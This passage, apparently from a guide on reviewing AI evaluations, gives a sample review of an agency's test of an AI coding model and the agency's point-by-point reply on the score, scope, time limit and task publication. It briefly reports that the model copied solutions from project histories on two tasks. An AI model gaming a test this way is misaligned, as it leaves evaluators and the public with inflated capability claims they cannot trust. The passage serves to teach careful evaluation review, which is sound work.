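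How cheating is scored makes less difference here than it did for METR. Counting the two copied solutions as successes would give a success rate of 58%, and leaving them out would give 56%.

**The published review.** The summary might read:

> We regraded 50 of the 200 tasks and disagreed with six of the agency's grades. Our best estimate of the score is 54%, though it could plausibly be from 45% to 63%. The report should not use 62% as its headline. Most of the tasks come from recent open-source programs, while many departments run much older software. Three of us think we can learn something useful from the results about routine maintenance in general. Lopez thinks we can learn almost nothing from them about departments' own systems. None of us thinks they support the claim about "most routine maintenance of government software". The model had one hour for each task. Khan believes it would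 have solved more tasks with more time, but we could not test this because the developer withdrew that version of the model on day 9. We relied on the developer's statement that it had not trained the model on these tasks. The agency gave us everything else we requested. We recommend regrading the other 150 tasks and publishing the full set. Our signed reports follow.

**The agency's reply.** The response document then takes the points one by one:

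> 1. *Headline score.* We agree. We have replaced 62% with 54% (range 45% to 63%) throughout the report and in the press notice. We will regrade the remaining 150 tasks and publish the result within 60 days.
> 2. *Copied solutions.* We agree. We have removed project histories from the test computers and will search all the saved results for copying.
> 3. *Claim about government software.* We agree. We now conclude that the model solved "about half of a set of mostly open-source tasks" (p. 2). Our next test will include older systems from three departments.
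> 4. *Time limit.* We agree that the score may understate what the model can do, and now say so on p. 5. Our next contract will require the developer to keep the tested version available until the review ends.
> 5. *Publishing the tasks.* We partly agree. Publishing all 200 now would let developers train on them. We have released 20 that we will not use again, and will release the rest when we retire the test, no later than December 2028.

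Regrading the other 150 tasks with two people on each would take about 300 hours. The agency's staff can do it, but they wrote the tests that went wrong. Jones should therefore pick another 20 tasks at random for Ito to check before the agency publishes a new score.
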